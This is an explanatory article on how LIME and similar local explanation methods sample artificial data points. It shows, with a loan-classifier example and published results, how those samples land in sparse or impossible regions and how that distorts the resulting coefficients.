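# Neighbourhood sampling and low-density regions in local explanations of classifiers

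## What is a local explanation, and why does it need artificial data points?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, usually by computing a probability for each class. Many classifiers, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, compute that probability in so many small steps that nobody can tell from the program itself why it made a decision. A local explanation describes why a classifier gave its output for one input, called the instance, and applies only near that instance. Post-hoc methods produce such explanations from a finished classifier without changing it. Most of them are also model-agnostic. Model-agnostic methods study how outputs depend on inputs and ignore the classifier's internal workings, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME, the best-known method, and its variants.

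Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a classifier that takes four numbers: age, yearly income, existing debt and years in the current job. The classifier returns the probability that the applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. One applicant is 29, earns €41,000, owes €15,000 and has been in the same job for three years. The classifier returns 0.62, so the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know why.

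Whoever has to answer may have no access to the classifier's code, but they can query it by entering other applicants, real or invented, and reading off the probability. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* starts from the same position, setting aside the training data and assuming only a black box that one can query at will. Raising the income to €45,000 might lower the probability to 0.57. This is informative, but a single query that changes one feature doesn't show whether the same raise would help if the debt were larger. Explanation methods make thousands of such queries and summarise the answers in a form a person can read.

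### From queries to an explanation

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set out a recipe that many methods share. For the loan it runs like this:

1. Draw artificial applicants, often thousands, by altering the refused applicant's figures or by taking figures from some chosen distribution. These are the perturbed points, and the distribution behind them is the sampling distribution.
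2. Query the classifier on each perturbed point and record the probability it returns.
3. Give each point a weight that falls with its distance from the instance. Some methods skip this.
4. Fit a surrogate, a model simple enough to read, to the recorded probabilities, so that heavily weighted points count most.

The points and their weights make up the neighbourhood. The explanation the applicant sees comes from the surrogate. A linear surrogate gives coefficients, which might show that, around this applicant, another €10,000 of income lowers the probability of default by 0.08 and another €10,000 of debt raises it by 0.11. A small decision tree gives rules, such as "debt above €12,000 and income below €45,000: refuse". In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) break the recipe into interchangeable modules and point out that the choice between the two should depend on the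 kind of answer wanted. They also warn that coefficients are comparable only if the features share a scale. A bar chart should not, for example, compare a coefficient per euro with a coefficient per year.

The usual mathematical statement comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The explanation of an instance $x$ is the surrogate

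$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of perturbed points, and $f(z)$ is the probability the classifier returns for a perturbed point $z$. The surrogate $g$ comes from a permitted family $G$, such as all linear models. $z'$ is a readable form of $z$. For a text, $z'$ might be a list of which words remain; for four numbers, it can be $z$ itself. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close $z$ is to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of squared differences between classifier and surrogate, weighted by $\pi_x(z)$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set this penalty to zero up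 to a fixed number of features and to infinity beyond it, which caps the length of the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues let the weight fall off along a bell curve. An artificial applicant at distance $D$ from the real one gets the weight $e^{-(D/\sigma)^2}$, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the curve drops. Measuring distance in standard deviations keeps features in euros from dominating those in years. With $\sigma = 1$, artificial applicants one and two units away get weights of 0.37 and 0.02. With $\sigma = 2$, the weights are 0.78 and 0.37, so the surrogate must also fit artificial applicants quite unlike the real one.

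### Why the training data will not do

The bank presumably has thousands of past applications on file, but the explainer may not have access to them and may therefore have to invent applicants. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) assumes that the explainer has neither the model's parameters nor its training data, and must generate inputs. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) also cites lack of access, and adds that a surrogate becomes more accurate when more points lie close by.

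They take this second reason from TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik described in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN imitates a whole neural network with one decision tree. Ordinary tree-building divides the training examples at every split, so the lower splits rest on very few of them. TREPAN instead generates as many further examples as a split needs, using the network as an oracle to label them. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, so an artificial example can combine an ordinary age with an ordinary income that seldom occur together.

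Real examples close to a single instance are scarcer than one might expect. Bourel (2019), in *Curse of dimensionality*, shows that when data are spread evenly in $p$ dimensions, a box that captures a fraction $r$ of the points must span $r^{1/p}$ of the range of every feature. If the bank has 1,000 past applicants and the surrogate needs the nearest ten, then $r = 0.01$, and with four features the box spans 32% of each range. If ages run from 18 to 80, the box around the 29-year-old covers ages 19 to 39. With ten features the figure is 63%, and lecture slides from Northeastern University (2023) put it above 95% for a hundred. Using fewer neighbours shrinks the box only a little and makes the fit noisier. Real applicants cluster, so a typical applicant would have closer neighbours than these figures imply, and an unusual one would have fewer nearby.

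Even many real neighbours can be unsuitable for fitting a surrogate. The bank may have refused all of them, and Sokol and colleagues note that a meaningful surrogate cannot be fitted to points that the classifier treats alike. Or income and debt may rise together among real customers, so their records cannot separate the classifier's response to income from its response to debt. Artificial points can vary income while holding debt constant, but some of them will describe people who do not exist.

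### Drawing, weighting and testing

Discussions of "locality" often conflate three decisions: where to draw the points, how to weight them, and where to test the surrogate.

Sampling and weighting can partly substitute for each other. Kopper's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* contrasts drawing points everywhere and then weighting them by closeness with drawing them close by in the first place. Given unlimited points, a sampling density $q(z)$ with weights $\pi_x(z)$ leads to the same surrogate as unweighted points from a density proportional to $q(z)\,\pi_x(z)$. This product defines what "near the instance" means for a given method. Suppose the only feature is income, which is normally distributed across the population, and an applicant is two standard deviations above the mean. If we draw points from the population and weight them with $\sigma = 1$, the product is a bell curve centred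 only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, because the population supplies many more points on the side towards the average. With a finite number of points, this approach is also inefficient, since most draws land far from the applicant and get almost no weight. Weighting can't make up for regions where the sampling distribution never puts a point.

A kernel width means little without its sampling distribution. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, list the two choices separately for six methods, and hardly any two methods share both. They argue that the neighbourhood controls what the explanation means, because it determines which part of the classifier's behaviour the surrogate imitates.

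The third decision concerns fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and classifier. Craven and Shavlik measured it as the percentage of held-out real examples on which tree and network gave the same class. Laugel and colleagues measure it on fresh points spread uniformly through a ball around the instance, a ball that plays no part in fitting the surrogate. The same surrogate could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore defines fidelity only relative to a stated evaluation distribution $\mu$, and measures the lack of it by the average squared difference

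$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[(g(z) - f(z))^2\big].$$

This average can hide a large error near the refused applicant, where accuracy matters most. If 5% of the test points lie close to the applicant and have a mean squared error of 0.20, while the other 95% have an error of 0.02, the average is only 0.029.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how to choose $\mu$. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), a paper on predicting frost, argues that a neighbourhood must follow the observed data as well as lie close to the instance, or the evaluation will mislead. Burger holds that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose, and that someone testing hypothetical changes may legitimately want a different one from someone describing plausible cases.

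Fidelity also has a limit as a measure of quality. Eshbaugh (2025) stresses in *Faithful to What?* that it measures agreement with the learned model and leaves open whether the model has learned anything true, so a surrogate that exactly copies a bad classifier has perfect fidelity.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone repeats the sampling or alters it slightly. Narrowing the kernel tends to reduce stability, because the fit then depends on a few nearby points, which change with each new sample. A stable explanation can still have low fidelity. For example, fixing the seed of the random number generator makes every run identical, even if the surrogate fits badly.

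### Rare, impossible and remote inputs

The density at a point is roughly the number of real inputs expected per unit of space around it. A low-density region, or sparse region, is a part of the input space where real data are rare. For example, a 22-year-old earning €180,000 falls in a sparse region. The age and the income are each within the range the bank has seen, but the combination hardly ever occurs.

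An inadmissible input breaks a known rule. For example, nobody has an age of −4, and nobody aged 29 has spent 35 years in the same job. Burger measures inadmissibility separately from rarity, as the probability that the sampling distribution assigns to inputs outside an explicitly stated set of permitted ones. The rules need some care, because an input can be absent from the data without being impossible. If the bank lends only to adults, its policy keeps 17-year-old applicants out of its files, but such applicants can exist. An age of 29.4 only departs from the way the bank records ages.

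Other inputs are possible but far from all the data, such as an income of €5 million when the largest on file is €300,000. The classifier would return a probability for such an applicant, but no training examples support it, and it may depend mostly on how that type of classifier extrapolates.

Remote inputs are always in low-density regions, but an inadmissible input can be close to many real ones. For example, many applicants owe nothing, so a check based on distance would accept an artificial applicant with a debt of −€200.

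Checks for low density usually compare a point with its neighbours. *ACE* (2025) presents a method for finding counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different class. To check density, it uses the Local Outlier Factor, which divides the local density at each of the point's $k$ nearest real neighbours by the local density at the point, then averages the ratios. A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its surroundings, and the method typically discards candidates above 1.5. Any such cut-off is a convention, and rescaling a feature or changing $k$ will move some points across it.

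### Two kinds of coverage

Sample coverage is the part of the input space around the instance that the perturbed points reach. Explanation coverage is the region, or the share of the data, for which an explanation is supposed to hold. The two can differ greatly. For example, the points may reach all of the space around the applicant and still produce a linear surrogate that is accurate in only a small part of it.

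Coefficients don't show the range of inputs over which they hold. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call this "unclear coverage" and worry that users will apply an insight to cases where it fails. They propose rules with explicit conditions instead. For a model trained on Lending Club loans, one such rule is that a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". A rule qualifies if at least a set share of the perturbed points that satisfy it (95% in their examples) receive the same class as the instance. Its coverage is the probability that a perturbed point satisfies it. Coverage therefore depends on the sampling distribution, so a rule that covers 20% of artificial applicants might cover 2% of real ones.

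Other authors use "coverage" differently. Poyiadzi and colleagues use it to mean the region of interest, which they model as a ball around the instance, and they draw their points from that ball. A simple surrogate can fit better in a smaller ball, but an explanation that holds only very close to one applicant is of little use. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses the word for the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and recommends reporting it along with the definition of the neighbourhood.

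### Why it matters which points went in

In an example from the second Poyiadzi paper, a customer refused by a bank wants to know what separates them from similar people the bank accepted. A regulator looking at the same model wants to find signs of discrimination. Points close to the customer and on both sides of the decision boundary suit the customer's question, but the regulator's may call for points spread much more widely.

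Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. To help someone decide whether to trust a model, they propose showing explanations for several representative instances. They describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. An explanation that lists the ID as a reason would expose a classifier's reliance on it, provided the perturbed points vary the ID enough to change the classifier's output.

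The loan classifier could have a similar fault. It might treat age sensibly for most applicants but erratically for 19-year-olds with high incomes, of whom the bank has seen almost none. If many perturbed points fall among those 19-year-olds, age may get a large coefficient, and a reviewer may reject the model over behaviour that affects no current customer. If none do, the explanation will not reveal the fault, which will matter if the bank starts lending to them.

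## Where do the points sampled by LIME fall?

The number of artificial applicants that land among those 19-year-olds with high incomes depends on LIME's sampling rule. For tables of numbers like the bank's, the rule is a default setting in LIME's Python library. Garreau and von Luxburg describe this rule in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) and analyse a simplified version mathematically. Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default itself.

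The library first divides each feature's training values into quarters, called bins. For the bank, the cut-points might be these:

| Feature | Cut-points | Refused applicant | Applicant's bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 31, 40, 51 | 29 | up to 31 |
| Income | €30,000, €40,000, €55,000 | €41,000 | €40,000 to €55,000 |
| Debt | €4,000, €10,000, €20,000 | €15,000 | €10,000 to €20,000 |
| Years in job | 2, 5, 11 | 3 | 2 to 5 |

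It then makes each perturbed point as follows:

1. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random, each with probability 1/4, whatever bins the other features got.
2. Draw a value within that bin from a truncated Gaussian, which is a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The curve takes its mean and standard deviation from the training values in the bin.
3. Query the classifier on the resulting applicant.
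4. Replace each feature by 1 if its value lies in the refused applicant's bin, and by 0 if it doesn't. This row of ones and zeros is the readable form $z'$.
5. Give the point the weight $\exp(-D^2/2w^2)$, where $w$ is the kernel width and $D^2$ is simply the number of zeros in the row.

By default, the library uses 5,000 points, the first of which is the refused applicant, unaltered. It fits a ridge regression to these points. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which pulls them slightly towards zero.

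One draw might produce a 58-year-old who earns €22,000, owes €13,500 and has been in the same job for four years. This person's row is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the weight is 0.64 with the default width for four features, 1.5. The regression uses only the row, the weight and the classifier's output, so a 58-year-old and a 33-year-old both count as "not in the applicant's age bin". The library's weight formula has a factor of 2 in the denominator of the exponent that the original LIME paper's formula lacks, so a library width of 1.5 corresponds to $\sigma = 2.12$ in the paper.

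The LIME library draws bins by their frequency in the training data, as a copy of the code on Hugging Face shows. Each bin has a one-in-four chance of being drawn unless many training values are equal. If 40% of the bank's applicants owed nothing, the lowest debt bin would hold all of them and the next would hold only 10% of applicants, so the library would draw those bins with probabilities of 40% and 10%. For a feature with named categories, such as occupation, the library draws a category by its frequency and records whether it matches the applicant's.

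Tabular LIME needs training data only for these column-by-column statistics, as a tutorial on nbviewer explains. The statistics don't describe how two columns vary together. Users can supply the statistics instead of the data, according to the library's *Releases* page on GitHub. The same page shows that the truncated Gaussian was added in a later release, so explanations from older versions are based on somewhat different points.

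### Counting cells

Picking one bin for each feature defines a cell. Four features with four bins each give $4^4 = 256$ cells. LIME spreads its points evenly over these cells, but real applicants are concentrated in some and rare or absent in others.

LIME places a sixteenth of its points, about 312 of 5,000, in the cell for applicants under 31 with more than 11 years in the same job. A 30-year-old with 12 years in the job is rare, but a 20-year-old with 15 years is inadmissible. LIME likewise places about 312 points in the cell for applicants under 31 who earn more than €55,000, whether or not the bank has such customers. If the ages in the youngest bin average 26 with a standard deviation of 3.5, about 11 of these points represent applicants younger than 20.

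In the extreme case, instances have the same ranking on both features, so the lowest quarter on one feature is also the lowest quarter on the other, and the same holds for the other three quarters. The data then fill 4 of the 16 cells, and 75% of LIME's points land in the 12 empty ones. With five features that all share the same ranking, the data fill 4 of 1,024 cells, and 99.6% of the points land in empty ones.

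Real features are seldom so closely tied. Suppose two features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. About 0.16% of real cases then fall in the bottom quarter of the first feature and the top quarter of the second. LIME puts 6.25% of its points there, about forty times the real share. The region has low density, though it isn't empty.

A cell can also be empty only because the sample is small. With ten features there are more than a million cells, so 1,000 past applicants leave at least 99.9% of them empty. This is true even if the features are completely unrelated, in which case LIME's points follow roughly the same distribution as the data. The share of points in empty cells therefore overstates the problem when there are many features. A fairer measure compares the density of the artificial points with that of the real ones, and must be calculated for each dataset.

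In their first paper, Garreau and von Luxburg play down the need to follow the data's distribution. They see sampling as a way to explore the classifier's values near the instance, and consider a Gaussian that mimics the data good enough for that. But their analysis assumes that the training data come from a Gaussian with independent features, in which case LIME's samples do match the data. The argument is much weaker for dependent features such as age and years in job. In the copy of the repository on uithub, LIME's developers list better ways to sample around a data point in tables as open work, with "some form of conditional sampling" as one idea.

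### How much do the nearest points count?

With five features, about 5 of the 5,000 points share the instance's cell, and nearly 1,200 share none of its bins. Weighting ought to compensate by favouring the nearer points. The default width, however, grows with the number of features $d$. LIME's documentation gives it as $0.75\sqrt{d}$. A point that differs from the instance in every feature has $D^2 = d$, so its weight is

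$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2 \cdot 0.5625\,d}\right) = \exp(-0.889) \approx 0.41,$$

however many features there are. The farthest possible point therefore counts two-fifths as much as one in the instance's own cell. With five features, the 5 points in that cell carry about 0.2% of the total weight, and the points that share no bin with the instance carry 19%.

Weighting also has little effect on a single feature. It raises the share of points with an income in the applicant's bin from 25% to 28% with five features, and to 26% with twenty. By default, then, a "local" LIME explanation for tabular data is close to a summary over the whole range of the data, expressed in terms of whether points fall in the same bins as the instance.

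Sources give different default widths. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, while an earlier paper by the same authors gives $0.75d$. Kopper reports $\sqrt{d}$ for the R version of LIME. *Source code for lime_tabular*, from DIANNA, a toolkit that wraps the Python library, sets a fixed default of 25. The table shows the weights from the formula above for each width, with five features.

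| Where the width is given | Formula | Width | Weight of the farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's documentation | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 1.68 | 0.41 |
| *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* | $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | 1.94 | 0.51 |
| Kopper, for R | $\sqrt{d}$ | 2.24 | 0.61 |
| *Explaining the Explainer* | $0.75d$ | 3.75 | 0.84 |
| DIANNA | 25 | 25 | 0.996 |

The Python library's code sets the default kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A wrapper can silently replace this default, as DIANNA's does, so anyone who reports a LIME result should check the code they ran. With a width of 25, there is practically no weighting by distance. The step from 0.41 to 0.51 matters less than it might seem, because the instance's own bin gets about 28% of the weight either way.

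Narrowing the kernel doesn't solve the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that with a very small width, only points in the same cell as the instance carry weight. Their rows consist entirely of ones, so there is no variation for the regression to fit and it returns a constant. The ridge penalty makes this worse, because with five features and a width of 0.3, the total weight is so small that the penalty shrinks every coefficient by about 94%. A user unaware of this might see coefficients near zero and conclude that no feature mattered.

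### What the coefficients measure

The main theorem in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the value that each feature's coefficient approaches as the number of points grows. The limit is the classifier's weighted average output over the points inside the instance's bin for that feature, minus the weighted average over the points outside it. The formula is this simple because LIME draws the features independently and the weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the other features have the same mix of values inside and outside the bin.

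As the width grows, all the weights approach 1 and the coefficient of feature $j$ becomes

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the same bin as } x_j\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\big]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins per feature and the averages run over LIME's perturbed points. With four bins the factor in front is 4/3. It corrects for the fact that the overall average already includes the instance's own bin. Since the default weights are so even, this formula is usually a fair guide to what the library returns.

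With 5,000 points, the library's coefficients are close to the limit. If the classifier's output has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the artificial applicants, the standard error from random sampling is roughly 0.007 on each coefficient. With the loan example's four features, the ridge penalty changes the coefficients by about 0.2%.

So a coefficient compares the classifier's average output inside a bin with its average output outside it, which is different from a slope. Suppose the classifier's probability of default falls by 0.08 for every extra €10,000 of income, at all incomes, and the artificial incomes average €24,000, €35,000, €47,000 and €78,000 in the four bins. The refused applicant earns €41,000 and belongs to the third bin. The other three bins average €45,700, which is €1,300 less than the third bin's average, so the coefficient is −0.01. Concluding from this that income hardly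 matters would be a serious mistake. An applicant who earns €39,000 is in the second bin, which averages €35,000 against €49,700 for the other three, so the coefficient is +0.12. The €2,000 difference in income changes the sign, although the classifier treats income the same way for both applicants.

In this example the kernel width does not affect the result, because the weights do not depend on which of the three outside bins a point falls in, and the other features cancel out. The width matters when the effect of one feature depends on another, for example if debt is harmful only at low incomes.

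The simplified version in the first paper behaves differently because it computes weights from the actual distance between points instead of counting mismatched bins. Garreau and von Luxburg find that, for a linear function, the average coefficients are proportional to the true slopes, but the factor of proportionality depends on the width and can be zero. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an instance at 0.6, whose bin runs from 0 to 0.67, their formula gives a coefficient of zero at a width of about 0.88, however steep the function. The coefficient has the opposite sign to the slope below that width and the same sign above it. They also show that the surrogate generally keeps some error even for a linear function, because it is built from bins and is therefore flat within each cell.

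Two instances in the same cell get the same sampling distribution and the same weights, so their explanations differ only by random variation. The refused applicant, for example, shares a cell with someone of the same age and time in the job who earns €54,000 and owes €10,500. If the probability also rises by 0.11 for every extra €10,000 of debt, the second person's probability is 0.47, and the bank grants the loan. LIME would still give both people the same coefficients, to explain a refusal in one case and an acceptance in the other. Conversely, when an instance lies at the edge of a bin, a slightly different training sample can move the edge past it. Garreau and von Luxburg note that this changes the coding of every perturbed point.

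The averages in the theorem also include points in empty cells. With two perfectly ordered features, the instance's bin for either feature contains four cells, three of them empty. The large-width formula gives each empty cell the same weight as the one that contains real people.

Independent sampling has an advantage, though, when the classifier ignores a feature. The classifier's average output is then the same inside and outside the instance's bin for that feature, so the feature's coefficient goes to zero as the sample grows. If the bank's classifier used income and ignored debt, LIME would give debt a coefficient near zero, even though the two rise together among real customers.

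### Sampling without bins

If users switch the binning off, the library draws each feature from a Gaussian with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, still independently of the other features. It measures distance in standard deviations and fits the regression to the values themselves, so the coefficients are slopes per standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000, a coefficient of −0.16 means that another €10,000 lowers the probability by 0.08. This is much closer to what most people would expect from a linear explanation.

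Without binning, LIME samples from a Gaussian, which is unbounded, so individual values can be invalid. If debts average €12,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, about 12% of the artificial applicants have a negative debt. If years in the job average 7 with a standard deviation of 6, about 12% have negative years in the job. Together, about 22% of the points have at least one of these invalid values. Binning prevents both, because the lowest bin starts at the smallest value in the training data.

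LIME centres the Gaussian on the average customer rather than the instance, which pulls the neighbourhood towards the average, as in the earlier one-feature example. With the default weights and $d$ features, the neighbourhood's centre lies a fraction $1/(1 + 0.5625\,d)$ of the way from the average customer to the instance. With four features the fraction is 31%, so if an applicant's income is two standard deviations above the mean, the neighbourhood's centre is only 0.62 standard deviations above it. With ten features the fraction is 15%.

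The `sample_around_instance` option centres the Gaussian on the instance, a first step towards sampling near it. In the code on Hugging Face, the option takes effect only when binning is off. Binning is on by default, so turning on the option alone leaves the sampled points unchanged, and the user gets no warning. The documentation also describes Latin hypercube sampling as an alternative to Gaussian draws. It spreads the points more evenly over each feature's range but doesn't reproduce correlations between features.

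### Images and text

For images and text, LIME makes its points by removing parts of the instance, so it needs no training data. The code on uithub divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, and hides each with probability 1/2 by painting it in its own average colour. With 50 superpixels, about 97% of the 1,000 samples hide between 18 and 32 of them, so hardly any sample resembles the original photograph with only one or two patches missing. For a text, the library picks a random number of distinct words, from one up to all of them, and deletes every occurrence of those words. Both versions compare the rows of ones and zeros by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows, and give a sample with half its parts removed a weight of about 0.5. Ordinary photographs don't have half their patches painted over, and few texts have half their words missing,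 so these samples too can be far from anything in the classifier's training data.

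## What happens when samples land where data are scarce?

LIME's default sampler spreads its points over the whole range of a tabular dataset, but points drawn close to the instance can also land where data are scarce. Burger measured how often this happens when points are generated by adding random noise to the instance, and compared two kinds of noise. Independent noise changes each feature separately. Covariance-preserving noise keeps the correlations between features, so if income and debt rise together in the data, a perturbed point with a higher income also tends to have a higher debt.

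### Rare combinations

The first test used two artificial features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. Burger drew 400 points around each of 30 instances, at three noise scales. Because the distribution was known, Burger could calculate the exact density at every point. A point counted as low-density if its density was below the 10th percentile of densities in a separate sample. About 10% of real points should therefore count as low-density, and 9.76% did in fresh data.

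| Noise scale | Independent noise | Covariance-preserving noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

On a plot, such data form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 1.40 along its length and 0.22 across its width. Independent noise at scale 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, which puts many points outside the ellipse. At the same scale, covariance-preserving noise has standard deviations of 0.70 along the ellipse and 0.11 across it.

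The baseline for these rates is 9.76%, the rate for real data, rather than zero. By that standard, independent noise at scale 0.25 does almost no harm. The rate of exactly 0.0% implies that none of the 30 instances was in or near the sparse tenth, because samples around such an instance would have counted as sparse too. The table therefore describes instances in well-populated areas, and the rates would probably be higher for an unusual loan applicant.

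Burger repeated the comparison on measurements from a breast-cancer dataset, judging sparsity by the distance to the ten nearest real records. At scale 0.35, for mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of about 0.998, 66.4% of the points from independent noise were low-density, against 11.7% with covariance-preserving noise. For mean radius and mean texture, whose correlation is only 0.31, the rates were nearly equal, at 7.5% and 7.3%. Some of the radius and perimeter points are probably impossible, because no closed outline can have a perimeter shorter than $2\pi$ times its average radius. A distance check treats such a point like any other outlier.

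### Impossible values

Preserving correlations between features did not reduce the share of inadmissible inputs in Burger's test. The test used five numerical features from Adult, a dataset of US census records: age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. An input was inadmissible if its age, capital gain or capital loss was negative, or if its working hours fell outside the range 0 to 168. Across 250 instances, with 5,000 points each, independent noise produced 72.9% inadmissible points and covariance-preserving noise 73.2%. Resampling whole records from the 150 nearest real ones produced none.

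The reason is that capital gain and capital loss are zero for most people. Noise centred on zero is negative half the time, so if the two features vary independently, the chance that at least one is negative is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. With a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the chance becomes

$$0.75 - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

The probability that at least one of the two values is negative is 57% when their correlation is 0.9 and 50% when they are perfectly correlated. Correlation determines which values occur together, but half the area of each bell curve lies below zero regardless.

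LIME's own sampler, with binning off, produced a different pattern on two numerical and four categorical Adult features. Only 0.2% of its points broke the numerical rules, because typical ages and working hours are far above zero. Yet a distance check flagged 35.9% of the points as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records that Burger had set aside. The share of impossible points is at least 0.2%, because Burger's rules cover only numerical limits. LIME draws marital status and family relationship separately, so it can also produce a never-married husband, which those rules would miss.

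The problem extends well beyond LIME. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) describe how shuffling one column of a table can create retired children and people who finished school before they were born. They count SHAP, another widely used explanation method, among the affected methods.

### Deleted words and grey patches

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's points differ from real data for text and images. Their text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. For each of 717 posts, they compared LIME's shortened versions with the most similar training posts, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With samples of 20, they found data shift, a difference between the two samples,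 for every post. They found label shift, a difference between the classifier's outputs on the two samples, for 515 posts with samples of 20 and for 716 with samples of 100. For photographs, they found both kinds of shift for all 188 images they tested, at every sample size from 50 upwards.

The tests do not show how unrealistic the points are. Twenty natural rewordings of one post would probably fail the same test, because they would resemble each other more than twenty separate posts do, just as LIME's versions do. The image test has the same weakness, since it compares masked copies of one photograph with different photographs of the same class. Larger shifts were associated with lower-fidelity explanations only in some cases.

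*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) offers more direct evidence of how a classifier responds to such images. The researchers ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 masked versions of each, and recorded the classifier's top label for all 100,000. A few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", dominated, which makes some sense for pictures full of grey patches. When a generative model filled the gaps with plausible content instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

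Suppose the photograph shows a dog. A grey patch can lower the probability of "dog" because it hides an ear, or because it makes the whole picture look more like a puzzle. LIME's regression assigns both effects to the area the patch covers, so a piece of background can appear to be evidence for the dog.

### Four classifiers that agree on every real record

Training selects a classifier by its performance on the training records. If two classifiers give the same answers on all of them, the data provide no reason to prefer either one, however much they differ on other inputs.

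Suppose the bank records two yes-or-no features, with $x_1 = 1$ if the applicant owns a home and $x_2 = 1$ if the applicant has buildings insurance. Every past applicant who owned a home had insured it, and nobody else had such insurance, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur in the data. The bank wants to approve homeowners, which we write as an output of 1. At least four simple classifiers do this perfectly on the past records. The last column of the table gives the coefficients of an unweighted linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of feature values.

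| Classifier | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Coefficients of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The coefficient of $x_1$ is the classifier's average output when $x_1 = 1$ minus its average output when $x_1 = 0$. All four classifiers have $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 1$, so the coefficients reduce to

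$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big], \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big].$$

The real records fix the sum of the coefficients at 1. How that sum is divided between home ownership and insurance depends only on two combinations that no applicant has ever had. If the bank retrained its classifier and got $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, the explanation would change from "only ownership matters" to "only insurance matters", even though every past applicant would get the same decision. Each explanation would accurately describe its classifier. If an uninsured homeowner applied, $x_1$ and OR would approve the loan, while $x_2$ and AND would refuse it.

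AND and OR get the same coefficients although they classify both missing combinations oppositely. Only the surrogate's constant term differs, at −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR, and a bar chart of coefficients omits it. Weighting by distance helps here. With LIME's default weights around the instance (1,1), each coefficient is 0.61 for AND and 0.39 for OR, because under AND changing either feature alone loses the loan.

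Sampling only real records avoids the invented combinations, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are then always equal, so the surrogate can't separate their effects. Coefficients of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 0.3 and 0.7. LIME's ridge penalty favours small, equal coefficients, so LIME would give each feature a coefficient of about 0.5 for all four classifiers. An applicant would be told that ownership and insurance count equally, even if the classifier ignores insurance.

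Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, have the same problem. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when its value becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. The unknown features have to be filled in, either from the data as a whole or only from records that match the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, point out that the two options agree only when the features are independent. If half the bank's applicants own homes, the first option gives values of 0.5 and 0 for classifier $x_1$ on (1,1), while the second gives 0.25 and 0.25 for all four classifiers.

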